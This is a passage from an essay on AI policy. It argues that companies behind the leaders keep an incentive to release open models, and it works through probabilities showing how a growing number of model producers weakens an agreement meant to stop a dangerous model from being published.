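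That reason to publish will remain when today's followers catch up. If Moonshot and Z.ai became leaders and began to charge for closed models, the company then in third place could win users by giving a model away. As training gets cheaper, more companies in more countries will be in that position.

Suppose an excellent agreement cut the chance that any given producer publishes a dangerous model to 1 in 1,000 per year. With six producers, there would be an 89% chance that none published one in twenty years. If the number of producers rose to thirty after the first ten years, the chance would fall to 70%. That assumes every new producer joins the agreement as soon as it can build such a model. A single producer outside the agreement could end the lock by publishing its model.
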